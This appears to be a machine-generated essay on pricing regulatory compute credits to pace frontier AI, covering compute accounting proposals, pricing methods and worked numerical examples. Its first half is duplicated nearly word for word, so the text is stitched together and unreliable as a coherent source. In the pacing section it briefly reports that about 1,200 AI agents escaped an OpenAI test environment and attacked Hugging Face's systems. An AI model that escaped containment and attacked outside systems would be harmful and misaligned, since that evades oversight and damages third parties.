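# Administered and market-set prices for compute credits in AI governance

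## What a compute credit scheme would count and charge for

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps by a chip) or, more roughly, in chip-hours. A compute credit would be a right to use one unit of compute. A regulator would decide which computing needs credits. Developers would obtain credits, hand them in after use, and pay a penalty for each one they lacked. The idea comes from environmental policy. In several parts of the world, power station operators already hand in a credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide their stations emit. No government appears to run a similar scheme for AI, so the evidence comes from proposals, economic theory and the record of existing credit markets, most of them environmental.

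The designers of a compute credit scheme must decide how credits are priced. An authority can set an administered price, which changes only at reviews or by a published formula. Or it can cap the number of credits it issues for a period and let auctions and trading produce a market-set price. The two approaches behave quite differently when demand for compute jumps or when a developer is deciding whether to pay or cheat. Under either approach, the scheme must define what it counts.

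### Why compute and not capability

People who want to supervise or slow AI development mostly care about what models can do and how dangerous they are, and both are hard to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for the rival developer Anthropic that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model 0.902, where lower is better. A limit on loss would therefore have caught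 GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored higher on an index of benchmark results, 149 to 137.

Compute is easier to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the standard case that training compute is simple and inexpensive to calculate, that it correlates with capability, and that a developer who avoids a limit by using less compute generally gets a weaker model. Developers also already have their own reasons to track how much compute each team uses, because chips are scarce and expensive. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites an estimate that the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60% in the year to October 2026.

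### The steps of a scheme

A working scheme would need roughly these steps.

1. The regulator defines covered compute, meaning the compute for which developers owe credits. This might be large training runs only, or all research, or everything down to answering customers' questions.
2. Developers log each job, with the chips it ran on and for how long.
3. Auditors check the logs, and look for chips that the logs leave out.
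4. The authority issues credits, by selling them at a fixed price, auctioning a limited number or giving some away.
5. At the end of the period each developer hands in one credit per unit of covered compute.
6. A developer without enough credits pays the penalty on the shortfall.

Administered and market-set prices differ only when the authority issues credits and when it sets the penalty. Defining, logging and auditing compute take the same effort under either, and an inaccurate count undermines both.

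A compute credit scheme has to settle whether the owner or the user of the chips owes the credit. These are often different companies, because some developers rent most of their compute from cloud companies, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If owners owe the credit, the regulator deals with cloud companies that may not know what their customers are doing, whereas if users owe it, the regulator has to find every customer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of all the leading developers at probably under half. A scheme that covered only those developers would leave out a great deal of capacity, some of it for rent.

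### What a credit is not

A compute credit scheme most closely resembles a tax on compute, under which a developer pays a set amount per unit and may use as many units as it likes. A credit that an authority sells at a fixed price without limit is effectively a tax. It stops being one once the authority limits the number of credits or lets holders trade them.

A fixed quota also limits compute use, but a developer that does not need its full quota cannot sell the rest to one that does. The main economic argument for tradable credits is that they allow such sales.

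Cloud providers also sell and give away "compute credits", which are prepaid balances that customers spend on computing. A regulatory credit gives a developer only permission to compute, and the developer still has to pay for the chips.

Current law uses compute as a threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024, defends thresholds as a way to pick out the few models that deserve more scrutiny. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties and can be fined for neglecting them, but the law doesn't charge for the compute itself or limit how much the developer uses. The threshold can also be set in the wrong place. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some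 that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, and since June it has recommended a threshold ten times lower. A charge on every unit of compute wouldn't depend on a threshold, but it would still collect less from an efficient developer than from a wasteful one with an equally capable model.

### The pacing debate

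Counting compute became a political issue in 2026 because of an argument over pacing, the deliberate slowing of the development of more capable AI. At the end of July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing. That same month, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on the industry to slow down, starting with outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, and then coordination with everyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call the same day. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei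 (2026) wanted legislation that included speed limits but still opposed a pause.

Among the opponents, President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that an industry racing for market share should police itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's *Global Times* describing the plan as an attempt to hold China back, while many Americans worry that China would overtake the US. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the think tank Institute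 for Progress, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour preparing for pacing, though they are unsure that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Holland & Knight warn that US courts could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, which is one reason to expect a government, rather than a group of companies, to set any limit on compute.

### What a regulator could count

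The most concrete proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that each frontier company devote at least 70% of its compute to external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers, and at least 25% to safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check these shares.

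The safety share is harder to police because much research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator cannot easily tell the two apart. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from that compute, so a company that used it for capabilities research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would still start the requirement at about 5%, low enough to do no harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it as evidence grows that the rules work. Companies could also misuse the customer service share by having an outside firm generate training data on their models and then buying the data back. The proposal would bar companies from buying such data and from training on customers' data.

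In November, Lifland (2026) described the accounting that a credit scheme would rest on in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how they use their compute, and third-party auditors would confirm that the jobs they can see match the report and that no compute is being used out of their sight. Lifland argues that almost any form of pacing needs this, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to do what the rules forbid.

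Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned this into a procedure a week later. Each company logs every workload under one of four headings: research and development (R&D), external inference, internal inference and monitoring. An entry records the chip type, the time window, the chip-hours and details such as the code and data used or the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed. Some entries also point to other jobs the workload launched. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities, even if it also helps safety. The company adds an estimate of idle chips and publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of some 30 non-capabilities projects drawn at random in proportion to their compute.

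Their example disclosure, with invented figures, looks like this before and after a company shifts compute away from capabilities.

| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
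| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If covered compute meant capabilities work, the first company would owe credits for 66 of every 100 chip-hours and the second for 20. If it meant all compute in use, each would owe credits for 93, so the credit would favour neither pattern.

Real figures are scarce, but Anthropic has published some. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. Non-capabilities work in the example takes nearly the same share of R&D, 4 parts in 68. Anthropic calls its estimate conservative and acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for making it.

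Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even when companies are trying hard to cheat. The effect of that projected error on a credit scheme depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is a share of all the company's compute, a developer that reports 20 units of capabilities work in every 100 could be doing 26, or 30% more than it has credits for. If it is a share of the capabilities work alone, the gap is about one unit. Two of the attacks that worry Dean and Larsen most, using outside compute and labelling capabilities work as something else, do not require an outright lie. Casper, Bailey and Schreier similarly argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that vague accounting rules leave room for gaming the thresholds in existing laws. A price on credits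 would strengthen the incentive to do so, since every chip-hour that a company moved into an exempt category would save it money.

### Why the unit matters for the price

Charging by the chip-hour would favor developers with the latest hardware, because some chips do more work in an hour than others. If a new chip does three times the useful work of an old one in an hour, a charge of $3 per chip-hour comes to $3 for a given amount of work on the old chip and $1 for the same work on the new one. The sample log in Dean and Larsen's proposal includes Nvidia's H100 and GB200, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2. Dean and Larsen would convert hours on all chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and have companies publish the conversion ratios. Those ratios would affect what each company paid, whoever set the price, and companies would lobby over them.

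Units of compute also differ in the harm they may do, and a conversion table for chips can't account for that. A FLOP of frontier research may add more risk than a FLOP that helps a customer draft a letter. The AI Futures Project's proposals to shift compute from research to customer service rest on that assumption. A simpler scheme would charge only for training runs. This would have worked tolerably when the EU drafted its AI Act and pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, but Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how developers have since come to rely on other methods, such as synthetic data and further training in reasoning. Compute spent while a model is answering can also substitute for training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* notes that on some benchmarks a reasoning model, which works through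 a problem at length before it replies, matched the performance that an ordinary model of similar size would need ten times the training compute to reach.

Research compute also varies in how much it contributes. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. If so, some small experiments contribute far more per FLOP than large training runs do, and a flat price per FLOP badly undercharges them. Lifland adds that delaying only the training runs lets better methods accumulate, which allows a sudden jump when the runs resume.

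A regulator can charge more for research than for customer service, or exempt customer service altogether. But then the amount each developer owes depends on how its workloads are classified, and Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define crisply. A flat charge on every FLOP is easier to audit, but it also charges for a lot of harmless activity. I expect most disputes under a real scheme would be about how to classify workloads rather than about the price.

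## What a compute credit scheme would count and charge for

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps) or, more roughly, in chip-hours. A compute credit would be a right to use one unit of compute. A regulator would decide which computing needs credits, and developers would obtain credits, hand them in after using the compute, and pay a penalty for each missing credit. The idea comes from environmental policy, where power stations in several parts of the world hand in a credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. No government appears to run a similar scheme for AI, so the evidence consists of proposals, economic theory and the record of existing credit markets, most of them environmental.

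The authority running a compute credit scheme can set an administered price for credits, which it changes only at reviews or by a published formula. Alternatively, it can cap the number of credits it issues for a period and let auctions and trading produce a market-set price. The two approaches behave quite differently when demand for compute jumps, or when a developer is deciding whether to pay or cheat. Under either approach, the scheme has to define what it counts.

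### Why compute and not capability

People who want to supervise or slow AI development mostly care about what models can do and how dangerous they are, and both are hard to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Replying for the rival developer Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not measure the effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model 0.902. Lower loss is better, so a limit on loss would have caught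 GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 scored 137 on an index of benchmark results and o3 scored 149.

Compute is easier to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the standard case that training compute is simple and inexpensive to calculate, that it correlates with capability, and that a developer who uses less of it to avoid a limit generally gets a weaker model. Developers also have their own reasons to track which teams are using compute, because chips are scarce and expensive. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites an estimate that the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60% in the year to October 2026.

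### The steps of a scheme

A working scheme would need roughly these steps.

1. The regulator defines covered compute, meaning the compute for which developers owe credits. This might be large training runs only, or all research, or everything down to answering customers' questions.
2. Developers log each job, with the chips it ran on and for how long.
3. Auditors check the logs, and look for chips that the logs leave out.
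4. The authority issues credits, by selling them at a fixed price, auctioning a limited number or giving some away.
5. At the end of the period each developer hands in one credit per unit of covered compute.
6. A developer without enough credits pays the penalty on the shortfall.

Administered and market-set pricing differ only at the stages where the authority issues credits and sets the penalty. Defining, logging and auditing compute takes the same effort under either, and an inaccurate count undermines both.

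A compute credit scheme has to specify whether the owner or the user of the chips owes the credit. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs from cloud companies. The regulator would have to find every user if users owed the credit, but owners may not know what their customers are doing with the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of all the leading developers at probably under half. A scheme that covered only those developers would leave out a great deal of capacity, some of it for rent.

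### What a credit is not

Compute credits most closely resemble a tax on compute, under which a developer pays a set amount per unit and may use as many units as it likes. If an authority sells unlimited credits at a fixed price, the scheme is effectively a tax. It differs from a tax once the authority limits the number of credits or lets holders trade them.

A fixed quota also limits use, but a developer that does not need its full quota cannot sell the rest to one that needs more. The main economic argument for tradable credits is that they allow such sales.

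Cloud providers also sell and give away "compute credits", which are prepaid balances that customers spend on computing. A regulatory credit gives a developer permission but no computing, so the developer still has to pay for the chips.

Present law uses compute differently, as a threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from 2024, defends thresholds as a way to pick out the few models that deserve more scrutiny. Developers who cross the threshold take on duties and can be fined for neglecting them, but the law neither charges for the compute itself nor limits how much they use. A threshold can also be set in the wrong place. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that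 advanced the frontier. Anthropic had accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, and since June it has recommended a threshold ten times lower. A charge on every unit of compute would cover training runs below any threshold, but it would still collect less from an efficient developer than from a wasteful one with an equally capable model.

### The pacing debate

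Counting compute became a live political question in 2026 because of an argument over pacing, the deliberate slowing of the development of more capable AI. At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI that same month, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei 2026), called on the industry to slow down, starting with outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, and then coordination with everyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call the same day. By November, Amodei wanted legislation that included speed limits but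 still opposed a pause (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that an industry competing for market share should police itself at all. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's *Global Times* describing the plan as an attempt to hold China back, while many Americans worry that China would overtake the US. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the think tank Institute for Progress, in *23 low-regret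 recommendations for AI policy*, favour preparing for pacing, though they are not sure its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Holland & Knight warn that US courts could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, which is one reason to expect any limit on compute to come from a government rather than a group of companies.

### What a regulator could count

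The most concrete proposals come from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that each frontier company use at least 70% of its compute for external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers, and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the shares.

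The safety share is harder to police, because much research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator cannot easily separate the two. The AI Futures Project would have companies publish nearly all the code and results from that compute, so a company that used it for capabilities research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would still start the requirement at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it as the rules are shown to work. A company could also use its customer-service compute for training by having an outside firm generate training data on its models and then buying the data. The proposal would bar companies from buying such data or training on customers' data.

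*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) describes the accounting that would underlie such a scheme. Companies would regularly report how they use their compute, and third-party auditors would confirm that the jobs they can see match the report and that no compute is being used outside their view. Lifland argues that almost any form of pacing needs this, since a company could otherwise do whatever the rules forbid on unmonitored chips.

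Dean and Larsen (2026) turned this into a procedure a week later in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company logs every workload under one of four headings: research and development (R&D), external inference, internal inference and monitoring. Each entry records the chip type, time window and chip-hours, and some entries also refer to other jobs that the workload launched. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Anything with a positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities, even if it also helps safety. The company adds an estimate of idle chips and publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random and weighted by compute.

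Their example disclosure, with invented figures, looks like this before and after a company shifts compute away from capabilities.

| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
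| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If covered compute meant capabilities work, the company would owe credits for 66 of every 100 chip-hours before the shift and for 20 after it. If it meant all compute in use, the company would owe credits for 93 both before and after, so the credits would give it no reason to shift anything.

Real figures are scarce, but Anthropic has published some. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. Non-capabilities work takes nearly the same share in the example, 4 parts in 68 of R&D. Anthropic calls its estimate conservative and acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for making one.

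Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even when companies are trying hard to cheat. This is a projection, and what it means for a credit scheme depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is a share of all the company's compute, a developer that reports using 20 of every 100 units for capabilities work could be using 26, or 30% more than it has credits for. If it is a share of the capabilities work alone, the gap is about one unit. Two of the attacks that worry Dean and Larsen most, using outside compute and labelling capabilities work as something else, need no outright lie. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, makes a similar complaint about the thresholds in existing laws, where vague accounting rules leave room for gaming.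 A price on credits would increase the temptation, since a company would save money on every chip-hour it moved into an exempt category.

### Why the unit matters for the price

The sample log in Dean and Larsen's proposal mixes Nvidia's H100 and GB200, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2, which do different amounts of work in an hour. If a new chip does three times as much useful work per hour as an old one, a flat charge per chip-hour lets developers with the new chip pay a third as much for the same research. Dean and Larsen would convert everything into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and have companies publish the conversion ratios. Under a credit scheme, those ratios would be part of the price, whoever set it, and companies would lobby over them.

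Units of compute also differ in the harm they may do, which a conversion table for chips can't capture. A FLOP of frontier research may add more risk than a FLOP that helps a customer draft a letter, and the AI Futures Project's proposals to move compute from research to customer service rest on that assumption. Charging only for training runs would be simpler but would work less well now than when the EU drafted its AI Act, when it would have been tolerable because pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how developers have since come to rely on other methods, such as synthetic data and further training in reasoning. The compute a model uses while answering can also substitute for training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* notes that on some benchmarks a reasoning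 model, which works through a problem at length before it replies, matched the performance that an ordinary model of similar size would need ten times the training compute to reach.

Research compute is not all alike either. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 innovations used to train two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. If so, some small experiments contribute far more per FLOP than large training runs, and a flat price per FLOP charges them far too little for what they contribute. Lifland adds that delaying only the training runs lets better methods accumulate unused, which allows a sudden jump when the runs resume.

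A regulator can charge more for research than for customer service, or exempt customer service. But then what each developer owes depends on how its workloads are classified, and Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. A flat charge on every FLOP is easier to audit, but it also applies to a lot of harmless activity.

Few people have written about what compute credits should cost. Apart from a handful of papers on compute taxes and tradable permits, the proposals set shares or limits. Lifland's example is a 10% cap on AI R&D compute, and the AI Futures Project's list of possible mechanisms has a single line on taxing and subsidising. The Institute for Progress proposes incentives for companies to move resources out of the riskiest automated research once it crosses a danger threshold, but names no price. In a repost of their proposal on the AI Futures Project's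 blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. Converting such a cap into a credit price would require knowing how much one more chip-hour of research is worth to a developer, which developers do not publish.

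## How an authority sets and revises a price

An authority that administers the price of compute credits must set it initially and decide when to change it. It can estimate the harm each unit of compute does and charge that amount. It can set a target for developers' total compute use and look for the price that reduces use to that level. Or it can charge just enough to cover the cost of running the scheme. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the choice should follow from the purpose of the charge, since a rate that funds inspectors may be unrelated to harm.

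A small invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Two developers each get a benefit of -A/x from using x units of compute. The benefit is a negative number that gets closer to zero as x grows, so every extra unit helps a bit less than the one before. A is 1 for the smaller developer and 4 for the larger one. Chips and electricity cost 0.01 per unit, and the authority adds a price p. An extra unit is worth A/x² to a developer, which keeps adding units until that value falls to 0.01 + p. So each developer uses

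x = √(A / (0.01 + p))

With no charge, the developers use 10 and 20 units, or 30 in total.

### Charging for the harm

The textbook method comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that people overdo an activity when somebody else bears part of its cost. A tax equal to that outside cost corrects the problem. If each unit of compute did 0.03 of harm to the public, a price of 0.03 would make the developers give up all the computing that was worth less to them than its full cost, leaving them at 5 and 10 units. The authority could set this price without knowing anything about the developers.

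To set the right price, the authority would need to know the harm done by one more unit. Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns a small chance of an enormous loss, so that harm is the extra probability of the disaster multiplied by the size of the loss. Faivre and Cen call such estimates inherently speculative. Suppose the authority's best guess of the harm is 0.03, but the true probability could be ten times lower or higher. The right price could then be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.3, and total use would range from about 26 units at the lowest price to about 5 at the highest.

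Harm per unit of compute also differs between developers. The first company to train a model more capable than any before it probably adds more risk than the fifth company to train a similar one, but both pay the same under a flat price. Faivre and Cen accept a flat price as a second-best approximation where harm varies.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that using compute does net harm to others. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), he points out that firms may learn from each other's training runs, and that people who build on a general-purpose technology create value its producers never get paid for. Under Pigou's rule, benefits like these would justify a subsidy, but Albrecht doesn't recommend one because he distrusts claims about both external costs and external benefits.

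### Charging to reach a target

An authority can avoid estimating harm by choosing a target for total use and setting the price to meet it. Legislators often make that kind of choice, and most pacing proposals already consist of a share or a limit. Suppose the target is 15 units, half of what the developers would use without a charge. The square roots of 1 and 4 add up to 3, so total use is 3/√(0.01 + p), where p is the price. For total use to equal 15, 0.01 + p must be 0.04, so the price must be 0.03. The developers then use 5 and 10 units.

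To set the price at 0.03, the authority had to know what compute costs, how much each developer gains from it and how quickly that gain diminishes. The cost is easy to find because there is a rental market for chips. Developers asked about their gains would have a reason to understate them. If the larger developer claimed to be a second small one, with A = 1, the authority would set a price of about 0.008 and total use would come to 22.5 units. Audited logs would reveal this lie, because a developer with A = 1 has no use for 20 units at a cost of 0.01.

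An authority can't tell from the logs how developers would respond to a higher price. In the example, a 1% rise in the full cost of compute (0.01 plus the charge) cuts use by about 0.5%. An authority that knew the cost and the starting total of 30 but guessed this response wrongly would miss its target by a lot.

| Cut in use the authority expects from a 1% rise in cost | Price it sets to reach 15 units | Total use that follows |
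|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 21.2 |
| 0.5% (correct) | 0.03 | 15 |
| 0.25% | 0.15 | 7.5 |

Nobody has charged frontier developers a price like this, so there is no direct measurement of their response. The rise in chip rents during 2026 is some evidence, but developers' demand was rising at the same time, so it's hard to isolate their response to the higher rents.

The authority can also learn from a trial price. If it charges 0.01 for a year and use falls from 30 to 21.2, it can work out how use responds to price and set the correct price the next year, provided nothing else has changed. But if there are only a handful of developers, each might cut back further than it wanted to during the trial, so that the authority concludes a low price is enough.

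### Charging for the cost of the scheme

Tobacco companies already pay fees that help fund their regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration. Faivre and Cen suggest a similar fee for AI and say the rate should be no higher than its purpose requires. To set the rate, an authority needs a budget and a forecast of use. If the scheme in the example cost 0.06 to run, a price of about 0.0022 would cover it, and total use would drop from 30 units to 27.

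A fee set to pay for auditors would probably be too small to slow anyone's work. The US standards agency NIST asked Congress for $73 million for AI work in the 2027 financial year. A million H100-class chips running all year supply 8.76 billion chip-hours, so raising the whole $73 million from them would take a fee of less than one cent per chip-hour.

### How a review works

The three methods need different data when the authority reviews its price. An authority that prices to cover its running costs can use its yearly budget. One with a target for use can check the logs, which Dean and Larsen would have companies summarise every two weeks, so it would learn quickly if it was missing the target. An authority that charges for harm has to wait for evidence of harm, and for rare disasters usable evidence may never become available.

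A formula can set the new price automatically from the logs. In the example, the authority could multiply the full cost of compute by (actual use / target)² at each review. After a year at a price of 0.01, the full cost is 0.02 and (21.2/15)² is about 2, so the new full cost is 0.04 and the new price is 0.03. This is the price needed to meet the target, and the authority reaches it after one review.

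The formula works this well only because the square matches how these developers respond. If a 1% rise in cost cut use by 1%, the same formula would keep moving the price between 0 and 0.03, and total use between 30 and 7.5 units, indefinitely. A gentler formula, without the square, would fix that case in one step. It would take longer with the original developers, leaving use at about 21, 18 and 16 units after the first three reviews. An authority unsure how developers will respond should probably use the gentler formula.

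Switzerland has used a similar formula for its carbon levy on heating fuels. The levy began at 12 francs a tonne in 2008, and the law raised it in steps when emissions missed targets published in advance. It reached 120 francs in 2022.

An authority that reviews the price at its own discretion can respond to things a formula leaves out, such as a new training method or a serious accident, but every review is also an opportunity for lobbying. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies are rich and technically sophisticated, while the people who would benefit from a tax are scattered, and they cite evidence linking corporate lobbying to lower effective tax rates. A formula doesn't remove this problem, but it concentrates the lobbying in the year when legislators write it.

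An authority will find it hard to revise its price often and also give companies long notice of changes. Companies plan data centres years ahead and want to know what computing there will cost, but AI changes so fast that a price set for three years would be badly out of date by the end.

### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Suppose the authority sets the correct price of 0.03 and then leaves it alone. If the cost of compute halves to 0.005, total use rises only from 15 units to 16, because the charge makes up most of what developers pay. A 300% markup would also give a charge of 0.03 at first, but the charge would halve along with the cost of compute, and use would rise to 21 units. If the cost instead rose by 60%, as H100 rents did in the year to October 2026, use under the fixed charge would fall to 14 units, slightly below the target.

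Better algorithms matter far more. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines a long-run capability scale with data on training compute and finds that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to IT之家, McCandlish added that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithms research, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

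In the example, suppose better algorithms let each unit of compute do the work of six old ones. At the unchanged price of 0.03, the developers now use only about 6 units, but those do the work of 37 old ones, more than the 30 units they used before there was any charge. A fixed cap of 15 units does worse. The developers want only about 12 units in total, so the cap has no effect, and they get the work of 73 old ones. If better algorithms made developers want more compute, as they might in reality, the cap would limit them to 15 units, but those would do the work of 90 old ones.

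To get back to the work of 15 old units, the authority would have to raise the price nearly eightfold, to 0.23, or set a cap of 2.5 units. Either adjustment depends on an efficiency figure that experts dispute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts an older estimate of about 3 times a year with a newer one of 16 to 60 times. The older figure covers only pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The newer one includes later stages of training and measures how little compute developers need to match a capability that others have already reached. In the example, a threefold gain would require a price of 0.11, and a sixteenfold gain would require 0.63. Under a formula that raised the price automatically, someone would have to choose one of these figures every year, and companies would have a lot of money at stake in the choice.

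### Rushing before a rise

A developer that hears of a coming price rise can do some of its computing early. Trained models and experimental results keep their value after the deadline, so this is easier than stockpiling most goods. Japanese households similarly brought purchases forward in early 2014, before the consumption tax rose from 5% to 8%, and spending dropped sharply afterwards.

AI developers have one reason to delay a job, which is that algorithms keep improving. At a sixfold improvement a year, efficiency rises by about 16% a month. Suppose the authority announces that the charge will rise from zero to 0.03, taking the full cost from 0.01 to 0.04. A developer that runs a job the month before the rise instead of the month after gives up a 16% improvement but saves three quarters of the cost. On these figures, developers would save money by bringing forward any job planned for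 roughly the first nine months after the rise, if chips are available.

Chips limit how much research a developer can bring forward before the charge starts. A developer can't find nine months of spare capacity, but it can temporarily move chips from customer service to research, or rent more. A burst of research just before the start date would be a bad beginning for a scheme meant to slow research down. The authority could instead raise the price in small steps. Twelve monthly increases of about 12% would take the full cost from 0.01 to 0.04 in a year. Since waiting a month is worth 16% in efficiency, developers would not gain by rushing. This assumes that the efficiency estimate is about right and that developers aren't racing each other for reasons unrelated to the charge.

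### Taxes to raise money and taxes to reduce risk

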